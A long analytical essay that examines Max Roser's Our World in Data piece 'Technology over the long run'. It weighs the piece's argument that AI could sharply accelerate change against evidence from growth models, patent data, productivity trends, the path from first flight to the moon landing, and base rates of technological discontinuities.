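# Max Roser's "Technology over the long run" and the plausibility of rapid change from AI

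## What the essay says and how it was published and received

*Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) is a short essay by Max Roser on how much technology can change the world within one human lifetime. It centers on a large timeline that runs from the first known use of stone tools, about 3.4 million years ago, through the lifetimes of children born today. Roser uses it to argue that people now live through unusually fast change, that artificial intelligence (AI) could make change faster still, and that the choice of which technologies to build is too important to leave to technologists.

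Roser founded Our World in Data, a free website that publishes charts, data and articles on large global problems such as disease, war and climate change. Oxford's economics department hired him as a postdoctoral researcher in early 2013, and that summer he launched the first version of the site as a side project. By his own account in the history of Our World in Data, he kept it behind a password for many months and counted 202 visitors in the first year.

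The site's work on AI came later and was partly intended for specialist readers. In *A new Our World in Data article on longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a team member wrote that the team wanted to do more to help longtermists (people who give heavy moral weight to the far future) and people working to reduce catastrophic risks. At the time, two colleagues, Charlie Giattino and Edouard Mathieu, were starting to chart data on AI.

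### The AI series and its two definitions

Roser's essay is one of five articles on AI that he published over about four months, going by the dates in Our World in Data's list of articles. The earliest, *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, is dated December 6, 2022. It follows the field from Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 and that could find its way out of a labyrinth, to the language and image models of 2022. Roser relies heavily on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a model learns. He reports that it doubled roughly every 20 months for six decades, and about every six months from around 2010. Parts of the article are now out of date, such as Roser's statement that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts. The article's stated purpose was to build a public collection of data so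 that people could form their own opinion of where AI is heading.

The next article, Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, is dated December 15, 2022, and covers what AI might do to society. An article on AI timelines, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, is dated February 7, 2023. *Technology over the long run* came after it, and on March 29 Roser added an article on investment, in which he argued that the field had advanced with few resources and that much more money was now going into it.

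In the December 15 article, Roser gives three reasons why people find it hard to take a world transformed by AI seriously. They underestimate how fast technology can change the world, because past transformations took generations. They first encountered human-like machines in films, so they associate the idea with vampires and zombies. And they fail to see how large the changes from powerful AI could be, because a future very unlike the present is hard to picture. Roser offers these as observations, without a survey of what people believe, and he doesn't account for people who have considered the prospect and still think it unlikely. *Technology over the long run* responds to the first reason, that people underestimate the speed of change. The December article had already made the point about childhood technologies and old age in almost the same words, and the later essay adds the chart.

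Roser defines two terms to help readers picture the future. The first is human-level AI, a machine or group of machines that can do the same range of intellectual tasks as humans. He notes that researchers often turn this into a threshold, such as software that can do at least 90% or 99% of the economically relevant tasks people do. A lower threshold is everything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Roser is uneasy with the label because a machine that matched people in every domain would far exceed them in many, given its memory and speed, and might still fail in ways no person would. His example of such a failure is an AI-generated picture of a horse with five legs.

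Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, regardless of its abilities. Roser borrows the wording of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, who describes it as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." Roser counts two precedents in human history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra quantifies it as a change in software that raises the growth of world output to 20–30% a year.

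Roser sets a very high bar for calling AI transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) plots world output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both lines turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution. The paper also cites a looser count by Robert Ayres, who finds five major technological transformations between 1770 and the 1980s, or about one every fifty years. Calling AI transformative in Ayres's sense is a much weaker claim than Roser's.

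Roser writes that human-level AI would certainly transform the world, but that AI could also do so without ever resembling a human mind. The expert opinion he cites in the essay concerns human-level AI, while his own claim concerns AI's effect on the world. His argument therefore depends on human-level ability leading to that effect, which he treats as close to obvious.

### The argument in five steps

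Roser does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. For most of history technology changed so slowly that the tools people grew up with were still central to their lives in old age.
2. For recent generations it has been common for technologies that were unimaginable in their youth to become ordinary later in life.
3. Intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so if AI adds to human intelligence, change that now takes decades might take a year or even less.
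4. Technology has also grown more powerful, and it gives great power to those who control it.
5. The public, and not technologists alone, should therefore decide which technologies get built and who controls them.

Roser supports the two claims about the past with the chart and a few examples, the best known being the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. His claim about AI is conditional. He writes that change "could speed up even more" and describes what might follow if it does, but gives no probability that it will. His firmest prediction is that he will likely see technologies in his lifetime that seem unimaginable to him today.

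Roser's political conclusion depends little on speed and follows mostly from the growing power of technology. His chart includes nuclear bombs as an example of a terrible innovation, and the question of who controls them would be just as serious if physicists had taken another century to build one. Speed adds urgency, since a society with one year to respond is worse placed than one with thirty. But a reader could reject the idea that AI will compress decades of change into a year and still agree with Roser about who should decide.

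The conclusion also depends on two premises that Roser leaves unstated. The first is that people whose lives a technology will change are entitled to a say in it, which few readers will object to. The second is that an informed public could change what gets built, and Roser offers no evidence for this in the essay.

### Dates and revisions

Our World in Data gives February 22, 2023 as the essay's date of first publication, but Singularity Hub, a technology news site, carried a copy 24 days earlier, on January 29. Singularity Hub also carried the article on AI timelines, from the same series, on December 18, 2022, 51 days before the date on Our World in Data. Two early copies suggest that the dates on Our World in Data mark something other than the day readers first saw the text, although a single one might be a labeling error.

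The December articles give some support for this. The one dated December 6 already refers readers to Roser's article on AI timelines, and in the one dated December 15 he calls it a companion article. He could have added those references later, though the only later revision he declares, in October 2024, was to grammar and layout. Most likely, Roser posted early versions of both the timelines article and *Technology over the long run*, then re-dated them on formal publication. Singularity Hub may instead have received an advance text, and no earlier posting of *Technology over the long run* has been found that would settle the question. The essay was in circulation by January 29, 2023, but February 22 is the date to cite.

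Roser made the same kind of light edit to this essay in October 2024. Reprints from before the edit show that the changes were small. For example, AI was "advancing very fast" and is now "advancing quickly." All five steps of the argument are the same. The summary under the title changed a little more, at an unknown date. An older version in Our World in Data's list refers to how different the world could be "in the future," while the current one has "in a few years or decades."

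The chart came from a conversation with Lizka Vaintrob and Ben Clifford. Roser thanks them in the acknowledgments, along with seven colleagues who commented on drafts, but does not describe the conversation.

### Many reprints, little criticism

Besides Singularity Hub, at least three outlets republished the essay. The World Economic Forum ran it in February 2023 as Roser's *This timeline charts the fast pace of tech transformation across centuries* (2023). Freethink's *Technology over the long run* and Big Think's copy are undated. The Living Library, a collection on innovation in governance, carries a long excerpt from Roser's *Technology over the long run* under civic technology. A user uploaded the chart to Wikimedia Commons on May 22, 2023, and the page for *File:A long-term timeline of technology, OWID.png* lists uses on the Afrikaans and Russian Wikipedias.

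The reprints suggest that editors expected readers to like the essay, but they don't amount to an assessment of it. Our World in Data publishes under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse its work with credit, so reprinting the essay costs almost nothing. Freethink and Big Think added no comment, and the Forum attached its usual notice that the views are the author's alone.

The Forum added three summary points, one of which overstates the text. Roser wrote that many experts believe there is "a real chance" of human-level AI within the next decades, but the Forum wrote that many experts believe it *will* arrive within decades. The reprints also drop the endnotes, leaving a stray footnote number after the line about change happening in a year or less. In the missing note, Roser credits the idea to Karnofsky and others and mentions early examples, so readers of the reprints saw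 the essay's boldest claim without its source.

Criticism, academic citations and online discussions of the essay are hard to find. Teachers do use the series it belongs to. Phillips Library's *History of AI and Neural Networks*, a guide for students at Aurora University, points them to the series' brief history of AI, though not to this essay. The lack of response is not evidence for or against the essay, because short, free essays for a general audience seldom draw formal replies, and most of its historical claims are individually uncontroversial.

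The closest thing to a scholarly critique of the essay is Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which addresses the wider genre. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. They sort the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics," each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider radical change inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. Fisher and Severini do not discuss Roser, but his use of "could" and "might" would put him nearer the weak group.

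One of Fisher and Severini's points does apply to Roser's essay. They ask what span of history is suitable for predicting technology, and observe that work on the longest spans has no agreed method, which is partly why arguments over it remain unresolved. Roser's timeline covers 3.4 million years, and he never defends using that scale to think about the next few decades, though he probably should have. But their strongest objections are to laws of history, and Roser, unlike Kurzweil, doesn't claim to have found one.

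### Can the public steer?

Roser's call for public involvement is blunter in the December 15 article. He warns that if the wider public stays out, a "small elite" at a few companies will decide how AI changes everyone's lives. To support this, he compares the $10 million to $50 million that the philosopher Toby Ord estimates was spent in 2020 on the alignment problem (keeping a powerful AI system under human control) with that year's $153 billion of corporate investment in AI. Roser describes the second sum as more than 2,000 times the first, which understates the ratio of about 3,000 to 15,000 that his own figures give. He proposes public funding, attention and engagement as the remedy. Our World in Data's topic page, *Technological Change*, adds that good governance can matter as much as the technology itself in reducing risks.

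The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reach a similar view from a different starting point. *Power and Progress*, their history of technology and prosperity, argues that new technology does not automatically bring widespread prosperity. Whether it does is "an economic, social, and political choice," a line that Eduardo Porter of Bloomberg quoted and an MIT news page reproduces. Acemoglu expects AI to have far smaller effects over the next ten years than Roser thinks possible. The two still agree about politics, which is good evidence that the political conclusion can hold without the forecast.

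An essay in the newsletter Slow Boring questions the familiar reassurance that technology makes everyone better off in the long run, which draws on the past 250 years and on disputes within particular political communities. Ships able to cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the Inca, whose society did not survive to enjoy any later benefit. The example supports Roser's claim that control matters, but it also exposes a gap in his "we all," because he does not say which public should decide about a technology that a few countries build and that affects the whole world. The Inca had no voice in Spain, and a well-informed Spanish public would not necessarily have helped them.

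There are also reasons to doubt that the public can steer the technology. Fisher and Severini cite studies in which people without technical training poorly understand how AI works and rely on metaphors and cues from elites. Competition is another obstacle. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the rewards of superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first. Some industry leaders treat the outcome as settled. In 2021, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the coming future as "unstoppable."

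Fisher and Severini accept that competition is a strong force, but they write that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Doubt about the forecast therefore leaves governments and others some room to act. They want far more political theorists, epistemologists and philosophers of history, science and technology in the debate, a broader group than Roser's "technologists" but much narrower than his "we all." Their argument is also awkward for Roser, because an essay that impresses readers with the speed of change can have an effect he may not have intended. It can draw citizens into the debate, but it can also persuade a company or a government to hurry.

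The weakness of Roser's conclusion in 2023 was that it asked readers only to become better informed. The site has since made a specific demand. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, dated December 7, 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that AI companies should have to publish how much computing power they use to train their models. The companies already have the figures, but outsiders mostly rely on the research group Epoch AI's estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

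Ritchie and her colleagues want to know how much of AI's progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power, because this affects how fast AI can advance. Chips, electricity and planning permission limit the growth of computing power. Better methods face no such physical limits, so if they account for most of the progress, AI's abilities could keep rising sharply and leave governments little time to react. Ritchie and her colleagues compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered whether growth came from longer working hours, which are limited, or from better machines.

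Roser built the first article of his series on this same quantity, and four years later the public cannot see it for the leading models. The demand is a good test of public influence, because it is easy to meet and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic say they favor openness. But it covers only the part of Roser's conclusion that concerns knowledge, since a company could publish every figure on the list and still decide by itself what to train next.

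## Does the timeline show that technological change is accelerating?

Roser's timeline is good evidence that technology changes far faster today than it did for most of human history, but much weaker evidence that the pace is still rising. The essay does not distinguish between these claims when it describes both an unusually fast present and a "trend towards increasingly rapid innovation."

### How Roser built the chart

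The chart has three parts, each on a different scale. The first is a spiral that starts at its center with the first use of stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and each turn covers 200,000 years. Twelve turns, or 2.4 million years, pass before human ancestors control fire. Roser then unrolls the spiral into a line for the last 12,000 years, because he needed more space to show agriculture, writing and the wheel. From 1800 he stretches the line further, and it continues in green past the present into the 22nd century.

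In an appendix to the essay, Our World in Data shows the same history on a linear scale, where every year takes up the same length. Roser rejected this version because almost all of the line is empty. On a line one meter long, the last 12,000 years would take up about 3.5 millimeters. The years since 1800, which include everything from the steam locomotive to the smartphone, would take up about 0.07 millimeters, roughly the width of a human hair.

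Stretching the line makes the order of the inventions readable, but readers can no longer judge speed by eye because the same length represents very different numbers of years in different places. The stretched part spreads recent inventions out, so if anything it understates how closely they followed one another. The extra space after 1800 also lets a chart-maker include inventions no more important than ones left out of the Middle Ages for lack of room, so the number of entries per century depends partly on the layout.

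### Why recent inventions crowd a list

Roser chose the entries himself and gives no rule in the essay for what counts as a major invention. Older evidence is also scarcer. His first date is based on two fossil bones from Dikika in Ethiopia with cut marks from stone tools, and his date for fire on burned bone and plant ash in a South African cave. These are the oldest traces that archaeologists have found and trust, but people may have first used stone tools and fire much earlier.

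Stone survives for millions of years, while rope, baskets and wooden tools usually rot. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) dates the first composite tools, which join a handle, a stone insert and some kind of binding, to about 300,000 years ago. People must have had bindings by then, but hardly any have survived to appear on a timeline.

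A much larger list than Roser's shows how many decisions go into making one. Asterisk describes the historical tech tree, an interactive chart of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis. Unlike Roser, its maker states the rules for choosing and dating entries. A technology must be practical knowledge that people created on purpose and gave a physical form, and it must offer a new capability. A technology with its own Wikipedia page probably belongs in the tree. The date is that of the first practical version or, for ancient inventions, the earliest find.

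Each of these rules affects the count. The hourglass appears in the 14th century because the oldest evidence for it is an Italian painting from 1338. The light-emitting diode could be dated to 1927, 1962 or 1968, depending on which version counts as the first. The Wikipedia rule probably favors the recent past, since volunteers have more source material for it. The tree also leaves out most gradual improvements, which may have made up much of premodern progress.

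One chart in Our World in Data's brief history of AI compares AI systems with human scores on standard tests. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human level, while later systems overtook people within a few years. Roser warns in an endnote against reading too much into this apparent speed-up, because it depends partly on when researchers began the comparison. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress there would look slower. The technology timeline should include a similar warning, but it doesn't.

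The selection effect can't explain away the gap between the Stone Age and the present. Suppose people have produced one major invention every two years since 1800, which is probably a low guess. For the 2.4 million years before the control of fire to match that pace, archaeologists would have to have missed about 1.2 million major inventions. That is far more than could plausibly have been lost, even counting perishable objects such as rope and baskets. But the selection effect could easily produce a twofold difference between the 19th century and the 20th, so a hand-picked timeline is close to useless for judging whether change has sped up since the industrial revolution.

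### World output since 10,000 BCE

Using economic output avoids having to choose which inventions to count, though it measures technology only indirectly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, calculated as 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year. It ends at $74 trillion, about fifteen and a half doublings later. Spread evenly, the doublings would have come nearly 800 years apart, but the latest took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

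Roodman's model has a simple core, to which he adds random shocks:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and output doubles at fixed intervals. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, so each doubling tends to come sooner than the last. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so every doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

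A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues drew a similar curve for world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population soon stopped following that curve, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. According to one reply to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, this naturally happens to any model fitted to early growth.

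Output has also fallen below the curve. For each date he tested, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data, simulated many possible paths forward, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, while all four figures since 1990 were low. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds much the same pattern, in which growth rates rose with the size of the economy until the last half-century, when they fell far below the trend.

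Growth stopped accelerating earlier in the richest countries. Incomes there have grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by Tom Davidson. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains how this can fit with thousands of years of acceleration. When new ideas get harder to find, the population has to grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. Growth can accelerate while higher output also leads to a larger population, but this effect ends once people no longer have more children as they get richer.

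Steady growth can still be very fast. At 2% a year, income per person quadruples in 70 years. Roser's point about lifetimes therefore does not depend on recent acceleration. People can see the world transformed between childhood and old age even if their great-grandparents saw just as much change.

### Patents, researchers and innovations per head

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked for breakthroughs in the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They scored each patent by dividing its similarity to patents from the next ten years by its similarity to those from the previous five. A patent scored high if it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. They counted the top tenth as breakthroughs and divided the yearly number by the US population.

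The index rises in three waves, in 1870–1880, in 1920–1935 and from 1985 on, rather than steadily. The method works reasonably well on about 250 famous patents, which on average rank at the 74th percentile, although Morse code and pasteurization rank in the bottom fifth. To allow for changes in language, Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score, which would also remove any general rise in the importance of patents. The index is therefore better for dating waves than for comparing their heights, which limits what it can show about acceleration.

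Research productivity appears to be falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. Their best-known example is the density of transistors on computer chips, which has doubled about every two years. The industry kept up that pace only by adding researchers. It needed more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher fell to about one eighteenth. The Center for Global Development also reports that innovation per researcher appears to be dropping.

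The most pessimistic measure comes from Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the 15th century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The curve he fitted to these rates peaks in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. As a check, he calculated US patents per resident, which peaked in 1916.

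The patent check has not held up. Reason (2005) noted that patents per head had fallen to half their peak by 1985 but were back to 75% of it by 1999, and Kelly and colleagues show total patents per head rising sharply after 1980. The list of events is more reliable than it sounds. Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and Charles Murray's separate count of human accomplishments, though two historians working by hand may well share the same biases.

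Dividing by world population is the larger problem. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) gives Huebner's figure for the time as seven important developments per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. But the world had more than ten times as many people in 2005, so it produced more than ten times as many developments. The total matters more for Roser's question, because people live with everyone's inventions. Huebner accepts that the 20th century had more innovations than the 19th.

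Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that people who produce innovations have become a smaller share of the world's population. If so, the number of innovations per person can fall without any innovator achieving less. Huebner's count is still a reason for concern, because a total that depends on a growing population to rise may stop rising when the population stops growing. Huebner listed AI among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again.

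### Did progress slow after 1970?

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was a one-time event. Electricity, running water, cars and antibiotics changed nearly every part of daily life, and a country can make those changes only once. Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou* (2019) quotes his description of the changes since 1970 as "evolutionary and continuous." His main measure is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In the United States, it grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970.

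Tyler Cowen, another economist, calls the slowdown the great stagnation and blames the loss of easy gains, such as free land and bright children who had never been to school. James Pethokoukis calls it the "Great Downshift" in a book discussed in The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?*. The stall in aviation and crewed spaceflight is consistent with a slowdown, but people who accept that there was one disagree about its cause. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* contrasts the investor Peter Thiel, who blames regulation and fear of risk, with the scientist Vaclav Smil, who stresses physical limits. Thiel's explanation leaves much more room for a recovery, because governments can repeal regulations.

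Kelly and colleagues argue that invention did not slow down when productivity growth did. The latest wave of breakthroughs in their index is comparable to the earlier two. They also find that productivity tends to grow faster in the ten years after the index rises. This makes the productivity slowdown harder to explain, because a wave that began in 1985 should have raised productivity growth long ago, and apart from a revival around 2000 it mostly hasn't.

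A second answer is that gross domestic product, the standard measure of a country's output, is a flawed measure of progress. Pictet notes that it probably misses part of what innovation does for well-being, especially in health. That is true, but the missing gains were also very large in Gordon's great century, when clean water and vaccines saved millions of children. Counting them might not make the years since 1970 look better by comparison.

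Patents, by contrast, can understate technological change. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* reports that inventors are producing more but that less of it is genuinely new. It identifies a surge of pioneering patents on neural networks between 2015 and 2019 as an exception, but finds a slowdown in that field too. Large language models came into general use after 2019, so patents look like a poor guide to progress in AI.

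It is well established that measured productivity growth has slowed in rich countries, but not that invention has. Gordon's book came out in 2016 and the patent texts end in 2010, so neither can settle the question for the current wave of AI.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

In his appendix, Roser writes that the last millennia saw "a continuous acceleration of technological change." Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can know this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the idea that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. He found that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition to faster growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

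Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the data. A classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer supports the smooth curve, but its population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological data conflict slightly with the smooth curve. Garfinkel concludes that people know very little about premodern growth rates.

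Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could change the result. But he argued that bad data leave the question open and do not favor jumps. He also argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better than a smooth one because it has more numbers to adjust, yet it fits the period after 1500 terribly. He added that smooth growth can look like a jump, because a small region or industry that grows very fast barely affects the world total until it is large, and then the total seems to take off.

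The best-known version of the jump theory is in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits world output since two million BCE with three modes of growth. In the fit, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, although the actual doubling time under industry was still about 15 years because the shift was incomplete. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple curve of smooth acceleration. That is a good fit, but Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor.

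How a researcher draws the graph can largely determine whether change appears to be accelerating. Roodman plots output by the number of years left before 2047, on a scale that gives the same space to the period from 1,000 to 100 years before that date as to the period from 100 to 10 years before it. On this scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle ripples." On an ordinary scale, the same numbers form a long, nearly flat line followed by a steep rise.

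The dispute leaves Roser's description of the change as "continuous" unproven, and his chart can't prove it because the essay names only a few inventions between 12,000 years ago and 1800, with gaps of several thousand years between the first ones. This matters less for the future than it seems to, because even if history consists of jumps and there is no trend to extend, another jump could still happen. Hanson projects from earlier jumps that the next growth mode might double output about every two weeks and could begin within a century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that he would still expect explosive growth without the smooth curve, though the arguments for it would be somewhat weaker. That seems fair, but a forecast from two or three past jumps is not much better than a guess.

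### How an unchanging process can take off

Koppl and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no special cause for the industrial revolution. People tinker with the goods they have, either changing one or combining several. The Wright brothers' airplane, for example, joined a glider to an internal combustion engine. If M(t) is the number of kinds of goods at time t, the model is:

M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)]

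C(M,i) is the number of ways to pick i goods out of M, and P times αᵢ is the chance that one such pick yields a useful new good. For a given i, this chance stays the same over time, but it is lower for larger combinations. In the version fitted to history, P is about 0.0006 and αᵢ is 1/(6i)², so α₁ is 1/36 and α₄ is 1/576.

Growth is slow at first because there are few goods to combine. With 50 kinds of goods, there are 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, and the formula yields about 0.28 new goods per step. With 100 kinds, there are 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million sets of four, and the formula yields about 4.4 new goods per step, almost 16 times as many. The curve stays nearly flat for a very long time and then rises steeply, even though the process stays the same.

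To connect this to income, Koppl and colleagues multiply M by a standard formula for capital and labor. The result fits world output from the year 1 to 2015 reasonably well, but this is a weak test because they chose the model's values to fit the data and took population from the historical record. Their claim that takeoff was certain to happen somewhere, at some time, also follows largely from the assumptions, because in the model the number of goods can't fall, and theft by rulers and others can lower P but never to zero.

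The assumption of fixed chances is hard to reconcile with the evidence that each researcher achieves less and less. Mises Wire makes a related argument against Huebner, that there are so many possible recipes that inventors have used the equivalent of about one grain of sand in the Sahara. But a recipe is useless until somebody tries it, and the equation assumes that every combination is tried at every step. With 1,000 kinds of goods there are about 41 billion sets of four. Long before there were that many combinations, the number of people available to test them would limit invention, and its pace would depend on how fast that number could grow.

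## What the path from first flight to the moon landing proves

On December 17, 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds and the longest 59. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the moon on July 20, 1969, 65 years and seven months later. A ten-year-old who heard about the Wrights' flights could have watched the landing on television at 75.

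The path from first flight to the moon landing is Roser's best example, and it shows that a field can go from a crude first success to an astonishing feat within a lifetime. But forecasting AI also requires knowing how often this happens, which we can't learn from one case.

### Rockets and public money

No airplane could have reached the moon, because wings need air for lift and aircraft engines need its oxygen. A rocket carries its own oxygen and works in a vacuum. The technology behind the landing developed from Robert Goddard's first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926, through the German V-2 missile, to the Saturn V that launched Apollo. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists six sudden jumps since 1783 in the greatest height human-made objects had reached. They came from balloons, a giant German gun, the V-2 and pellets sent up in 1957, and none came from an airplane.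 Aviation and rocketry did overlap, since aircraft companies built much of Apollo's hardware and Armstrong had been a test pilot.

The 66 years from the Wrights' flight to the moon landing depend on the choice of starting point, so the figure does not measure the speed of progress. Roser calls the Wrights' flight the first in human history, but people had flown in balloons since 1783, 186 years before the landing. Counting from Goddard's rocket gives 43 years, and counting from the gunpowder rockets of medieval China gives about 700. Roser's point that such change can fit within a lifetime holds only for the 43-year and 66-year counts.

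The Wrights spent roughly $1,000 of their own money. The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which draws on NASA's original budget documents. More than a third of that money went to rockets. NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966 at about 4.4%, based on official outlays of $5.9 billion out of $134.5 billion. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives a higher figure of 5.3% for 1965, probably because the main federal budget at the time excluded trust funds such as Social Security.

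In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the moon, and the landing followed eight years later. Progress in those last years was this fast largely because the US government, at the height of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, decided to fund it.

### What one case can prove

The first flight was in 1903 and the moon landing was in 1969, which shows that a change this large can happen within one lifetime. So it is wrong to dismiss rapid change from AI only on the ground that the world never moves that fast.

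It has much less to offer someone who already accepts that fast change is possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will transform the world within 20 years. The evidence is that at least one field in history advanced as fast as flight did. There are so many technologies to choose from that the reader would expect to find such a field whether or not AI is about to transform anything. Say the chance of finding one is 99% if AI will transform the world in that time and 95% if it won't. The evidence then multiplies the odds by about 1.04, which raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 20.7%. These numbers are invented, but any two chances that close together would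 barely change the estimate.

A reader might be split evenly between two views. The first is that change on this scale can't happen in a lifetime, so AI has no chance of causing it. The second is that it can happen, and AI has a 30% chance of causing it. This reader's overall estimate starts at 15%. The flight example rules out the first view, which doubles the estimate to 30%. Few people can make this big update, because nearly everyone already knows about the moon landing. The 30% itself has to come from other evidence.

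### Technologies that came late or not at all

A more useful figure would be the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including failures. Roser's timeline can't provide one because its past entries are all technologies that were successfully developed.

The history of flight also includes many failures. In the 1960s, airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, the British and French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. Only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' own airlines. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. In September 1969, a task group advising President Nixon laid out plans that included a moon base, and 57 years later NASA had still not launched the first uncrewed mission for one. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026) reported in October that the agency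 expected to launch it by the end of the year.

Flying cars, by contrast, failed for lack of buyers. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, flew in 1949 and later won approval from US regulators, but very few people bought one, and Taylor built only a handful.

Hand-picked failures are no better as evidence than hand-picked successes, so the fairest test uses forecasts written down in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel review the list in 2002, and it judged that fewer than half had come true on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This is only one list, and an innovation on it could be far smaller than a moon landing. Still, it suggests that the share of predicted innovations that arrive on time varies a great deal between fields,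 and that computing has one of the better records.

### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts, a research group, tried to measure something close to a base rate. Its researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, chose a measure for each, such as the length of the longest bridge, and collected historical data. For each new record, they calculated how many years the improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by two a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

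The researchers examined 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of the trends were too noisy for the jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced clear jumps of a century or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Of the trends examined, 32% had at least one such jump.

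That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a stricter test would keep about a third of these, or 8% of the 50 technologies.

Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. Airplanes went from about 30 miles per hour to more than 2,000 mostly through steady improvement, so a technology can change radically within a lifetime without a sudden jump. The AI Impacts figures therefore give a base rate for jumps, but they are little help in estimating how often decades of steady progress add up to an enormous change.

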